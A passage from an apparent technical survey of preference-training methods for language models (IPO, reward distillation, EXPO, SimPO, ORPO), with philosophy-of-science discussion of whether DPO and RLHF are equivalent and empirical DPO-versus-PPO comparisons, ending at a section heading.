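To train on this objective without reinforcement learning, Azar and colleagues follow the derivation of DPO up to a point. Let $h_\pi(y,y')$ be the amount by which the policy's log-odds for $y$ over $y'$ exceed the reference model's. For the optimal policy, $h_\pi(y,y')$ equals the difference between the two win rates divided by β. Nobody knows the win rates, but a regression on individual judgments has the same solution. Each judgment enters the regression twice, once in each order. With the chosen response first, the target is $1/\beta$, and with the rejected response first, it is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from a constant,

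$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(h_\pi(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as $h_\pi$ grows, but the IPO loss rises again once $h_\pi$ passes $1/(2\beta)$. With two responses, a uniform reference model and unanimous judgments, a model trained to the IPO optimum produces the winner 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1.

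*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, calls IPO "preference model free" because its derivation doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model. IPO still gives every response a score, since β times the response's log-ratio estimates its win rate up to a constant. But the win rate summarizes people's choices and need not cause them. It exists even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no latent reward can explain.

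The win rate also depends on the opponents, whereas a latent reward does not. In the table, C's reward is 1 higher than B's whatever the opponent, but C's win rate is 15 percentage points higher than B's if every opponent is A and 23 points higher if every opponent is C. A developer who changes which responses people compare therefore changes what IPO aims for. According to the survey, an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method that treats preference training as a game between policies and looks for an equilibrium.

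Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small problems with no language model. In one, preferences among three responses form a cycle, and a fourth response beats each of them 75% of the time. They report that at β = 0.1 IPO favors the fourth response, while DPO favors the first because it beats the second 99% of the time. But if all pairs are compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, which puts the fourth on top, with a win rate of 69% compared with 50% for the first. The reference model was uniform, so DPO's optimum also favors the fourth response. The reported difference must come from something else, perhaps an uneven sample of comparisons. On balanced data, IPO and DPO weight the responses differently but rank their scores in the same order.

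IPO doesn't fix all of DPO's problems. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not how far either probability moves from the reference model's. As with DPO, a policy can have the lowest possible loss while nearly always producing a response that nobody judged. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that such a policy's divergence from the reference model can be unbounded.

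A fixed margin may also be too small to reverse a strong initial preference for the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model's log-odds for the chosen response are below $-1/(2\beta)$, a policy with zero IPO loss still makes the rejected response more likely. Yang and colleagues found the same limit in DPO, and in both methods it arises because the objective is designed to keep the policy close to the reference model.

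### Putting an explicit reward back

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, agree that unanimous judgments are a problem for DPO, but they solve it by restoring the explicit reward model. They consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and a policy that can set each response's probability separately. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected response approaches zero, as long as every chosen response keeps some probability. Almost all the probability can therefore go to responses outside the dataset. Changing β affects how quickly training approaches such a policy but doesn't prevent it.

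Their method first fits a reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons and uses it to score the training responses. It then trains the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match the explicit ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)-\beta\,h_\pi(y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

This is distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. If the reward model puts two responses 2 points apart and β is 0.1, the policy should shift their log-odds by exactly 20. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the training pairs cover every possible response, the policy with the lowest loss is the optimal RLHF policy for the same reward. The proof holds for any finite reward, whether or not it came from a Bradley–Terry fit. The policy generates nothing during training, so the procedure is almost as simple as DPO. The reward model can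 also be larger than the policy.

Apart from a factor of 2 in β, IPO is the special case of distillation in which every chosen response scores 1 and every rejected response scores 0. When each pair has a single judgment, IPO therefore gives a narrow preference the same target as an overwhelming one. A reward model can learn from similar pairs which preferences are strong, and distillation passes this information to the policy.

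Fisch and colleagues also point out an odd feature of IPO. Suppose the data show that A beats B and B beats C. At β = 0.1, IPO puts A and C 10 apart in log-odds, relative to the reference model. Adding the judgment that A beats C shrinks the gap to 6.7, although the new evidence favors A. The smaller gap is the right one for IPO because it matches the win rates when all three responses are equally common opponents. IPO's derivation assumes that both responses in a pair are independent draws from μ, and data without the third pair violate that assumption. Real datasets also violate it because they leave out most pairs.

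To compare the methods, Fisch and colleagues built a summarization task in which the training data misrepresented how much people prefer long summaries. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgments of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel the dataset. The oracle scored the longer summary higher in 61% of the pairs that differed clearly in length. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time, and scored the resulting policies with the oracle.

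When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, every distilled policy beat both DPO and IPO. The best policies in those cases came from a "pessimistic" method, which aims to improve on the reference model even under the least favorable of several plausible reward models. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. Adding the pessimistic method's extra penalty to DPO without a reward model gave no benefit over the distilled policies, which suggests that the explicit reward accounted for much of the gain.

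The test favored explicit rewards in two ways. The judge was a reward model built from the same base model as the ones being distilled. The researchers also trained the pessimistic method's five reward models on subsets with different length biases, so the design used their knowledge of what was wrong with the data. On Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, where they introduced no bias, the gains were small. The pessimistic method beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. Against DPO directly, it won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%.

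These results weaken the case for doing without a reward. Even if a reward model is not needed to define the goal, it may still help by smoothing noisy judgments before they reach the policy.

### Explicit preference optimization

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of the claim in *Explicit Preference Optimization: No Need for an Implicit Reward Model*. Their method, EXPO, starts from properties that a good loss should have instead of from RLHF.

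Their first objection is that DPO can't improve a policy where it is bad without damaging it where it is good. DPO's loss depends on the policy only through its shift away from the reference model, so the same preferences produce the same shift from any starting point. In an example with two prompts and two possible responses to each, 75% of people prefer the first response in both cases. The reference model already produces that response 75% of the time for one prompt but only 25% of the time for the other. The table gives the probability of the preferred response after training on unlimited judgments.

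| | Reference model starts at 75% | Reference model starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 90% | 50% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 96% | 75% |
| EXPO (regression version), λ = 0.2 | 75% | 65% |

Hu and colleagues prove that every loss in a broad family, which includes DPO and IPO, has this defect. They call a policy optimal if its probabilities match people's preferences. For example, if 75% of people prefer one response to another, an optimal policy produces the preferred response three times as often as the other.

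Their second objection concerns β, which should let developers choose any mixture of the reference model and this matching policy. When β is very large, DPO and IPO return the reference model, but as β approaches zero, they approach a policy that always gives the most popular response. Hu and colleagues also argue that practices such as early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) break the link to RLHF, because the derivation of DPO assumes that nothing restricts the policy.

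The first two objections also apply to RLHF. With an accurate reward, RLHF would give the same results as the DPO rows in the table, because it has the same optimal policy. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian terms, if the reference model already reflects people's preferences, RLHF and DPO count those preferences twice, once in the prior and once in the evidence.

Whether the matching policy is a better goal depends on the task. In an example from Hu and colleagues, people like two answers almost equally and strongly dislike a third, so a good policy would alternate between the first two. But if 25% of people prefer a false answer to a true one, a policy that matches their preferences gives the false answer a quarter of the time, while maximizing reward with a small penalty would nearly always give the true one.

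EXPO comes in two versions. The first adds two separate terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term makes the policy match the comparisons. The second is ordinary next-token training on responses sampled from the reference model, and λ sets its weight. The second term becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response that the reference model sometimes gives, so even unanimous judgments can't push the losing response's probability to zero. With two responses that the reference model gives equally often, the policy produces the one that every judge prefers 95% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 75% at λ = 1.

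The second version is a regression. Let $p_\pi$ be the policy's probability of the chosen response divided by its total probability for the pair, and define $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the same way for the reference model. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(p_\pi-[\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-\lambda)]\big)^2\Big]$$

When each pair has many judgments, the loss is lowest when the policy's preference is a weighted average of the reference model's preference and people's. If those two agree, the policy does not change.

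This guarantee is weaker on real data. With one judgment per pair, the regression's target for the chosen response in the first column would be 0.2 × 75% + 80%, or 95%. The policy would stay at 75% only if the network averaged over many similar pairs instead of fitting each one.

The subtitle also overstates what the method does. The first term of the first version equals $-\log\sigma(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x))$, which is the DPO loss with β = 1 and a reference model that makes every response equally likely. It is a Bradley–Terry fit in which the log-probability of a response serves as its reward. Hu and colleagues also define their optimal policy through the Bradley–Terry model, and in an appendix they write it as the exponential of a latent reward, rescaled to sum to 1. If preferences are cyclic, no such policy exists. EXPO changes the goal and removes the reference model from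 the implicit reward, but only IPO does not assume a latent reward.

In a synthetic test with matching probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, EXPO recovered them when λ was tiny, while DPO and IPO converged to the first response alone. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After adjusting for length, the regression version of EXPO won 20.3% of comparisons, DPO 16.7% and IPO 13.3%. Without the adjustment, EXPO and DPO tied at 14.6%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with EXPO gave more varied responses than one trained with DPO and won more often against the dataset's preferred answers. The gains are modest, and the new goal, the different form of regularization, or both could have produced them.

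### Dropping the reference model too

EXPO still needs responses or probabilities from the reference model. Two other losses need neither. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, start from a mismatch between DPO's reward and the way language models generate text. Generation uses only the policy's own probabilities, while DPO's reward is a ratio to another model. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses this average as the reward:

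$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and γ is a target margin. Meng and colleagues recommend ranges that include β = 2.5 and γ = 1. With these values, the difference inside σ is zero when the average log-probability per token is 0.4 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. The geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities is then about 1.5 times that of the rejected response.

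Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, also remove the separate fine-tuning stage. They found that fine-tuning a model only on chosen responses made the rejected ones more likely too, since both are plausible answers to the same prompt. Their loss adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

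The odds are $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the geometric average of the response's token probabilities. The first term of ORPO's loss trains the model to produce the chosen response, and the second trains it to prefer that response to the rejected one. Since λ, the weight on the second term, was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main experiments, ORPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning.

An objective without a reference model drops the second of RLHF's five commitments, which is to seek high reward while staying close to that model. It also drops the log-ratio that allowed Rafailov and colleagues to describe a policy as a reward model. In SimPO, β only scales the reward and no longer sets the penalty for moving away from the starting point.

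The latent reward is also harder to find in SimPO. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) presents SimPO as a Bradley–Terry model with a margin, which Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call a home advantage. In sport, everyone knows which team is at home before the game, but SimPO always gives the advantage to the rejected response, which nobody knows until the person has chosen. If two responses have equal rewards and the margin γ is 1, the formula gives each a 27% chance of winning, so the chances don't add up to 100%. The margin is a training device, so SimPO's loss no longer describes how people choose.

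Meng and colleagues compared these losses in four settings, after tuning each method. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned from the base model | 15.1% | 11.8% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 20.3% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned from the base model | 18.2% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
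| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 35.6% | 28.5% | 44.7% |

IPO has the strongest theoretical case against the Bradley–Terry model, yet it did worse than DPO in every row. So did ORPO, although Hong and colleagues had reported that it beat DPO by 6.4% to 0.8% on a smaller model, Phi-2, on the same benchmark without the length adjustment. Their DPO baseline may have been weak, since their DPO training of Llama 2 failed so badly that they couldn't evaluate the outputs.

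Most of SimPO's advantage over DPO came from the margin and the division by length, so its lead doesn't show that the reference model was a hindrance. In the first setting, SimPO fell from 21.5% to 16.8% without the margin and to 11.9%, below DPO, without the division by length. Hu and colleagues point out that developers can add both to other losses, and that many already normalize DPO-like losses by length.

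The methods rank differently in later comparisons. Hu and colleagues found that EXPO beat SimPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, and Gopalan and colleagues found that IPO did better than DPO on exam questions. The order seems to depend on the data, the tuning and the benchmark. All these tests used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

Dropping the reference model saves some time and memory. Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less running time and 10% less memory use than with a standard DPO implementation, which doesn't store the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a 70-billion-parameter reference model takes 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory, but warns that a model trained without one is freer to drift or collapse.

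The SimPO loss has the weakness that Azar and colleagues found in DPO, because it keeps falling as the gap between the responses grows, and it has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate, but they saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, and their policies stayed fairly close to the starting model. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large language models. Hu and colleagues say that developers can never train SimPO to convergence. Developers still have to keep the policy near its starting point, but with SimPO they do this by choosing when to stop training.

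## What it takes for two training methods to count as the same

Rafailov and colleagues agree with Azar and colleagues that RLHF and DPO share an optimal policy. Rafailov's group concludes that DPO is a simpler way to do RLHF, while Azar's group concludes that developers need a different objective. Gopalan and colleagues dispute that the two methods share an optimum for real networks. A proof or an experiment could settle the factual part of this disagreement, but the rest is about what makes two methods the same.

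Philosophers of science have long asked when two theories count as the same. *Respecting Boundaries* (2023) reports Thomas Barrett's argument that anyone who commits to a way of identifying a theory's content also commits to a standard for when two theories are equivalent. Something similar seems true of training methods. People will probably call DPO and RLHF the same if they identify a method with the policy it aims for, but probably not if they identify it with what developers do.

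None of this literature mentions preference training. Its application to DPO is an extrapolation throughout, and the philosophers concerned might reject it.

### Translation without loss

Newton's *Principia*, published in Latin in 1687, and its 1729 English translation contain the same theory of motion. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) begins with this easy case and surveys attempts to deal with harder ones, in which physicists change the mathematics as well as the language. In 1788, for example, Lagrange replaced Newton's forces with a function related to energy and derived the same motions from it.

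To count as the same, two theories must at least make the same predictions. The natural counterpart for training methods is that they produce the same policy from the same comparisons, reference model and β. The policies need not match exactly, since two PPO runs that differ only in their random seeds usually end with slightly different policies, and nobody calls them different methods. A fair test would therefore be whether DPO and RLHF policies differ from each other by more than those from repeated runs of either method do.

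Most philosophers require more than matching predictions to count two theories as the same. Particles always have definite positions in Bohmian mechanics but not in standard quantum theory. The two arguably predict the same measurements, but few people call them the same theory. In the 1970s, Clark Glymour and W. V. Quine proposed a stronger standard, under which two theories are equivalent if the claims of each can be systematically translated into the other so that true claims stay true.

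Glymour took this to require a unique translation in both directions, which turned out to be too strict. Physicists can describe electromagnetism with fields or with potentials, and many different potentials correspond to the same field. For example, raising every voltage in a circuit by 5 volts doesn't change what the circuit does. Physicists still use the two descriptions interchangeably, because they regard potentials that give the same field as describing the same physical situation. Weatherall therefore required only that translating there and back return the original description or one that already counts as the same.

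DPO's derivation fits this pattern closely. Translating a reward into its optimal policy and back can change the reward only by shifting it by the same amount for every response to a given prompt. If only differences in reward between those responses matter, as only differences in voltage do, the translation loses nothing.

Whether DPO and RLHF count as the same method depends on what the reward is for. The level of a reward model's scores has no effect on the policy that RLHF trains, but the *Poolwise* experiments found that it carried useful information about which prompts had received better answers. Anyone who counts that information as part of the reward model's content should say that DPO discards it. Weatherall finds the same dependence in Newtonian gravity, where whether two formulations are equivalent depends on a prior decision about which descriptions count as the same.

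The translation also needs the reference model. In the earlier example, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, so the true reward gaps are both 1. If a developer releases the optimal policy without the reference model, a user who assumes that the reference model was uniform will calculate gaps of 0.49 and 0.59.

Researchers who think that the equivalence fails for real models mostly accept this standard and argue that DPO doesn't meet it. Their best evidence is Gopalan and colleagues' example with one adjustable number, in which RLHF turns the rewards (1, 2, 0) into a policy whose implicit rewards are (−0.5, 0.5, 0), apart from a shared constant. Under the original rewards, people prefer response 1 to response 3 in 73% of comparisons. Under the recovered rewards, they would do so in only 38%. RLHF produces the same policy from both sets of rewards, but calling them equivalent for that reason would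 ignore a difference in the choices people made. The translation therefore fails Weatherall's requirement that it preserve what people can observe.

Defenders, who hold that only the computation changes, can answer that the translation works again if both networks can express the same rewards. They therefore share a standard with those who hold that the equivalence fails, but the two sides disagree over which sets of rewards and policies to compare. Proofs can show what follows from each choice, but researchers would have to measure what trained reward models and policies can express to find out which choice describes real projects.

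Two theories can translate perfectly into each other and still be about different subjects. The mathematics of a pollen grain drifting in water also describes stock prices if "price" replaces "position", but a theory of pollen is not a theory of the stock market. *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* (2019) therefore argues that any account of equivalence needs an account of what the symbols mean.

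In DPO, the quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ stands for a latent reward, while in IPO it estimates a win rate. More algebra won't settle whether it is really a reward. It would help more to check whether people's choices behave as a latent reward requires, for instance whether majorities ever prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### The same problem, a different procedure

The claim that only the computation changes resembles a distinction from vision research. Marr (1982) argued in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*, that one must understand any information-processing device at three levels, and he used a cash register as an example.

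The top level describes what the register does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because we expect three things of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and the steps by which it adds them, such as carrying when a column exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical machinery. Marr calls the top level "computational theory", which is confusing in the debate about DPO because people who say that DPO changes only the computation mean a change at his middle level.

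In Marr's terms, Rafailov and colleagues claim that RLHF and DPO solve the same problem by different procedures. The problem is to find the policy that best balances staying close to the reference model against scoring well on the reward that best explains the comparisons. Even if they are right, the two methods could differ greatly at Marr's lower levels. Marr points out that every way of representing information makes some of it easy to find and the rest hard. Decimal notation, for example, makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and binary does the reverse.

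An explicit reward model makes it easy to score responses but hard to find the best policy. DPO produces a policy that is ready to use, but the absolute level of the reward is then very hard to recover.

Philosophers disagree about what belongs at the top level. Frances Egan includes only the mathematical function the system computes. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, reply that this leaves out half of what Marr wanted, an explanation of why that function suits the task in the system's environment.

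RLHF and DPO derive from the same KL-penalized objective, so for Egan a proof that they have the same solution would be enough to count them as the same. But one reason for the penalty was to guard against an unreliable reward model, and DPO has no separate reward model. Either that reason no longer applies, or DPO's implicit reward is unreliable in the same places and the reason still applies in another form. On Shagrir and Bechtel's reading, one would have to know which is true before calling the two problems the same.

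Marr's levels also show that part of the dispute over misspecification is about how to describe the problem. If the problem is to find $\pi^*$ and the network can't express it, RLHF and DPO both fail, in different ways, and the difference lies in the procedure. If the problem is to find the best policy that the network *can* express, RLHF with an accurate reward solves it, while DPO solves a different problem. Gopalan and colleagues' calculations are correct under both descriptions. The second is arguably closer to what a developer wants, since only a policy that the network can express can be deployed, but it assumes an accurate reward, which RLHF doesn't have either.

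Marr recommends looking at failures for evidence about which algorithm a system uses, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. He and Tomaso Poggio rejected their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes because it didn't fit the evidence from perception experiments, but they kept their theory of what the brain computes. The analogous test for DPO would be to give both methods the same goal and then make the task harder, with few comparisons, unfamiliar prompts or very long training.

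DPO and RLHF could still be solving the same problem if they failed differently under such conditions, but the difference would matter. Pillow (2024) criticizes Marr for unduly favoring the top level over the other two, and the criticism seems apt for training methods because users get the policy that a particular procedure produced, including its errors.

### Worked examples

In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used the word "exemplars" for the concrete solved problems from which students learn a science and on which researchers model new solutions. Physics students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but couldn't do the problems at the end. The difficulty goes away when they see that a problem is like one they have already solved.

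Researchers work in the same way. Galileo saw that a ball rolling down one slope and up another behaves like a pendulum. Huygens then analyzed a solid pendulum by imagining it as many of Galileo's simple ones, and Daniel Bernoulli calculated the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum. All three solutions use one law, but Kuhn thinks the law by itself would have been nearly useless to anyone who didn't know the problems.

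RLHF and DPO supply different exemplars. RLHF's is a reward model that is then used to train a policy, and DPO's is a formula for the optimal policy turned into a loss on pairs. This difference affects how developers fix problems. When judgments are unanimous, an RLHF developer can regularize the reward model, but Azar and colleagues changed the loss. Meng and colleagues likewise put a length correction into the SimPO loss, whereas an RLHF developer might have corrected the reward model.

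The view that no reward is needed depends on this standard more than the other two views do. Its supporters can accept that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. They take from DPO the general approach of starting with preference pairs and a policy, then looking for a good loss. SimPO and ORPO follow this approach but drop the reference model, which DPO's derivation requires. The equivalence theorems therefore do little to refute this view, since they concern DPO rather than the methods its supporters built later.

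Kuhn also warns that a person can translate a theory into their own language, accept the translation, and still be unable to think in the new terms. Lambert remarks that people often miss that DPO learns a reward model, and this may be an example. Anyone can do the algebra that turns a DPO policy into a reward, but a developer who learned preference training from DPO may never have a reason to do it.

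The evidence for a change of this kind is historical. It includes which solutions textbooks teach first, how researchers respond to a new fault, and whether people who work on one method read and use results about the other. Some of this evidence is ambiguous. For example, Lambert gives DPO and its relatives their own chapter, but in a textbook on RLHF.

A new exemplar is also weak evidence that a method's assumptions or aims have changed. Bernoulli solved the water tank problem in a new way using the old law. Kuhn notes that solid-state physicists and field theorists share the Schrödinger equation but have only its elementary applications in common. RLHF and DPO researchers could similarly share the formula for $\pi^*$ and still split into separate specialties just because they apply it to different problems.

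### What a reformulation can add

Hunt (2020) argues in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations* that two formulations of a scientific theory can agree on every fact about the world and still give people different ways of understanding it. His test is whether the reformulation changes what one needs to know, or what it is enough to know, to explain something. Writing "V" for "5" everywhere changes neither, so it is trivial. People who think DPO and RLHF are equivalent sometimes write as if only convenience were then at stake, an inference Hunt rejects for scientific theories.

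Hunt's *Symmetry and Reformulation* (2022) gives a small example that passes this test. To find the absolute value of the product $xy$, one can multiply the numbers and then remove any minus sign, which requires knowing the sign of each number. One can also multiply their absolute values, in which case the signs don't matter. His main example from physics is Hamilton's version of mechanics. When a system has a suitable symmetry, one of its momenta stays constant, and Hamilton's equations let a physicist replace that momentum with a number and ignore one direction of motion. In Lagrange's version, the corresponding velocity can still vary, so it stays in the problem.

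DPO also appears to pass the test, because its derivation removes the need to know the normalizer. Its savings in memory and computing time account for much of its popularity, but they don't count toward the test. Hunt classes speed and convenience as practical benefits, separate from a change in what one has to know.

The change also has a drawback by his criteria. He considers modularization, or breaking a problem into parts that one can treat separately, a significant feature. RLHF does this by learning the reward separately from the policy, and DPO merges the two. Shi and colleagues' result about data efficiency depends on that merger.

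A skeptic might reply that all this improves our understanding of the formulas but not of why trained models behave as they do. Hunt considers a similar objection and answers that we always understand an explanation through some set of concepts, so a nontrivial change in the concepts also changes how we understand the phenomenon. For DPO, this answer is more convincing when one can point to a result. Gopalan and colleagues' projection is a good candidate, because treating each policy as a reward let them explain why changing only which pairs people compare can make a policy better or worse. Findings that researchers reached through one formulation after missing them in the other would be further evidence.

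Rafailov and colleagues could accept Hunt's argument and still claim that DPO optimizes RLHF's objective. Azar and colleagues could use it to explain how a method with the same optimum led them to a different goal. But the argument concerns equivalent formulations. If RLHF reliably produces better policies than DPO from the same comparisons, the two methods differ in their results, and the first thing to explain is why.

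## Whether the reward model or the fresh samples explain the difference in results

Reinforcement learning now tends to produce slightly better policies than DPO from the same human comparisons. Ordinary DPO leaves out two parts of RLHF with PPO, the separate reward model and the responses that the policy generates as it trains. Comparing the two methods therefore can't show which part explains the difference in results.

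*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) both compare DPO with PPO. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) adds simpler methods that only imitate good responses. Two other papers change fewer things at once. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses one loss throughout and varies the responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses one source of scores for each task, so that only the age of the responses varies.

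| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Implicit reward only** | Ordinary DPO in Xu and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues; IPO in Tang and colleagues | DPO with a KL penalty on new samples in *The Importance of Online Data* |
| **Explicit reward model** | Reward distillation in Fisch and colleagues; DPO on responses sampled once and then scored in Swamy and colleagues and Lanchantin and colleagues; IPO on a shuffled record of an online run in Tang and colleagues | PPO in Xu and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues and Tajwar and colleagues; online IPO in Tang and colleagues; online DPO and GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues |

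GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is related to PPO and compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt. DPO and PPO are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both the reward model and the use of fresh responses. Comparing methods in the same row isolates the effect of fresh responses, and comparing methods in the same column isolates the effect of the reward model.

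The upper right cell has only one entry. A DPO policy could also label its own new responses with its implicit reward, but it is already the optimal policy for that reward. If the labels matched the rates that the implicit reward predicts, the updates that raise and lower each response's probability would cancel on average, and training would change nothing.

### Why fresh samples should add nothing

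In most reinforcement learning, an agent learns new facts by practicing. A program learning a video game, for example, tries a move and gets the true score from the game. In RLHF, the scores come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, so they contain no information about people's preferences beyond those comparisons. Tang and colleagues point out that learning online therefore may not have its usual advantage in RLHF. Tajwar and colleagues classify RLHF as offline model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent practices against a learned model of its environment.

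Swamy and colleagues add that, given a reward model, one could in principle compute the optimal policy by working backward from finished responses, without drawing any samples. Sampling is then only a way to do a calculation that would otherwise be too large. If sampling produces a better policy than DPO does, either it makes the calculation easier or training the reward model extracts information from the comparisons that DPO misses.

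There is no puzzle when the scores come from a source other than the reward model. If people judge the new responses, or a program runs tests on new code, every sample adds new information.

### The comparisons of 2024

In April 2024, Xu and colleagues reported that PPO beat DPO on every task they tried. They used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and safety, and Code Llama 34B for the programming results below. They also tested iterative DPO, which trains in rounds and labels new responses from the latest policy before each round.

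| Task and measure | Before preference training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from an outside reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, interview-level problems solved in five tries | 10.1% | not tested | 9.3% | 18.0% |
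| CodeContests, test problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The programming results are the most dramatic, but they are weak evidence about whether the reward model or the fresh samples explain the difference. PPO could run the tests on each new program, while ordinary DPO learned only from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset. But iterative DPO on APPS also had the tests, and it still ended up slightly worse than the model it started from. Tuning may be part of the reason, since PPO at first cut the share of introductory APPS problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised it to 44.4%.

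The dialogue result is more informative because a reward model supplied the scores. Iterative DPO closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to ordinary DPO's by 42% to 30% and to iterative DPO's by 36% to 28%, with the rest ties.

Tajwar and colleagues, also writing in April 2024, separated the effect of sampling from that of what they call a negative gradient, which is training that explicitly makes bad responses less likely. PPO uses both, while DPO uses only the negative gradient. In tests ranging from small artificial problems to language models trained on UltraFeedback, each helped, and their benefits were complementary. Sampling mattered most when the reference model rarely produced the best responses. When it already produced them often, plain supervised training on good responses could be enough.

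In June 2024, Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO and with PPO on the same comparisons from each of five datasets, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. PPO did better on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

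They also varied the reward model while keeping PPO. When they used the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, enlarging it from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters increased the gain over the starting model from 5.8 to 10.3 points. But the PPO policy's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of better results on grade-school math. So a better explicit reward doesn't automatically give a better policy.

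In May 2024, Tang and colleagues built a setting in which they knew the true preferences. They used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model in place of people to relabel four public datasets. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these labels with the IPO loss. In the online runs, they first trained a separate preference model of the same size on the labels, then used it to judge pairs of responses that the current policy had just generated. They scored the results with the golden model.

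At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The researchers tuned the training settings only for the offline runs, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the difference. In both methods, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting policy.

### Responses outside the data

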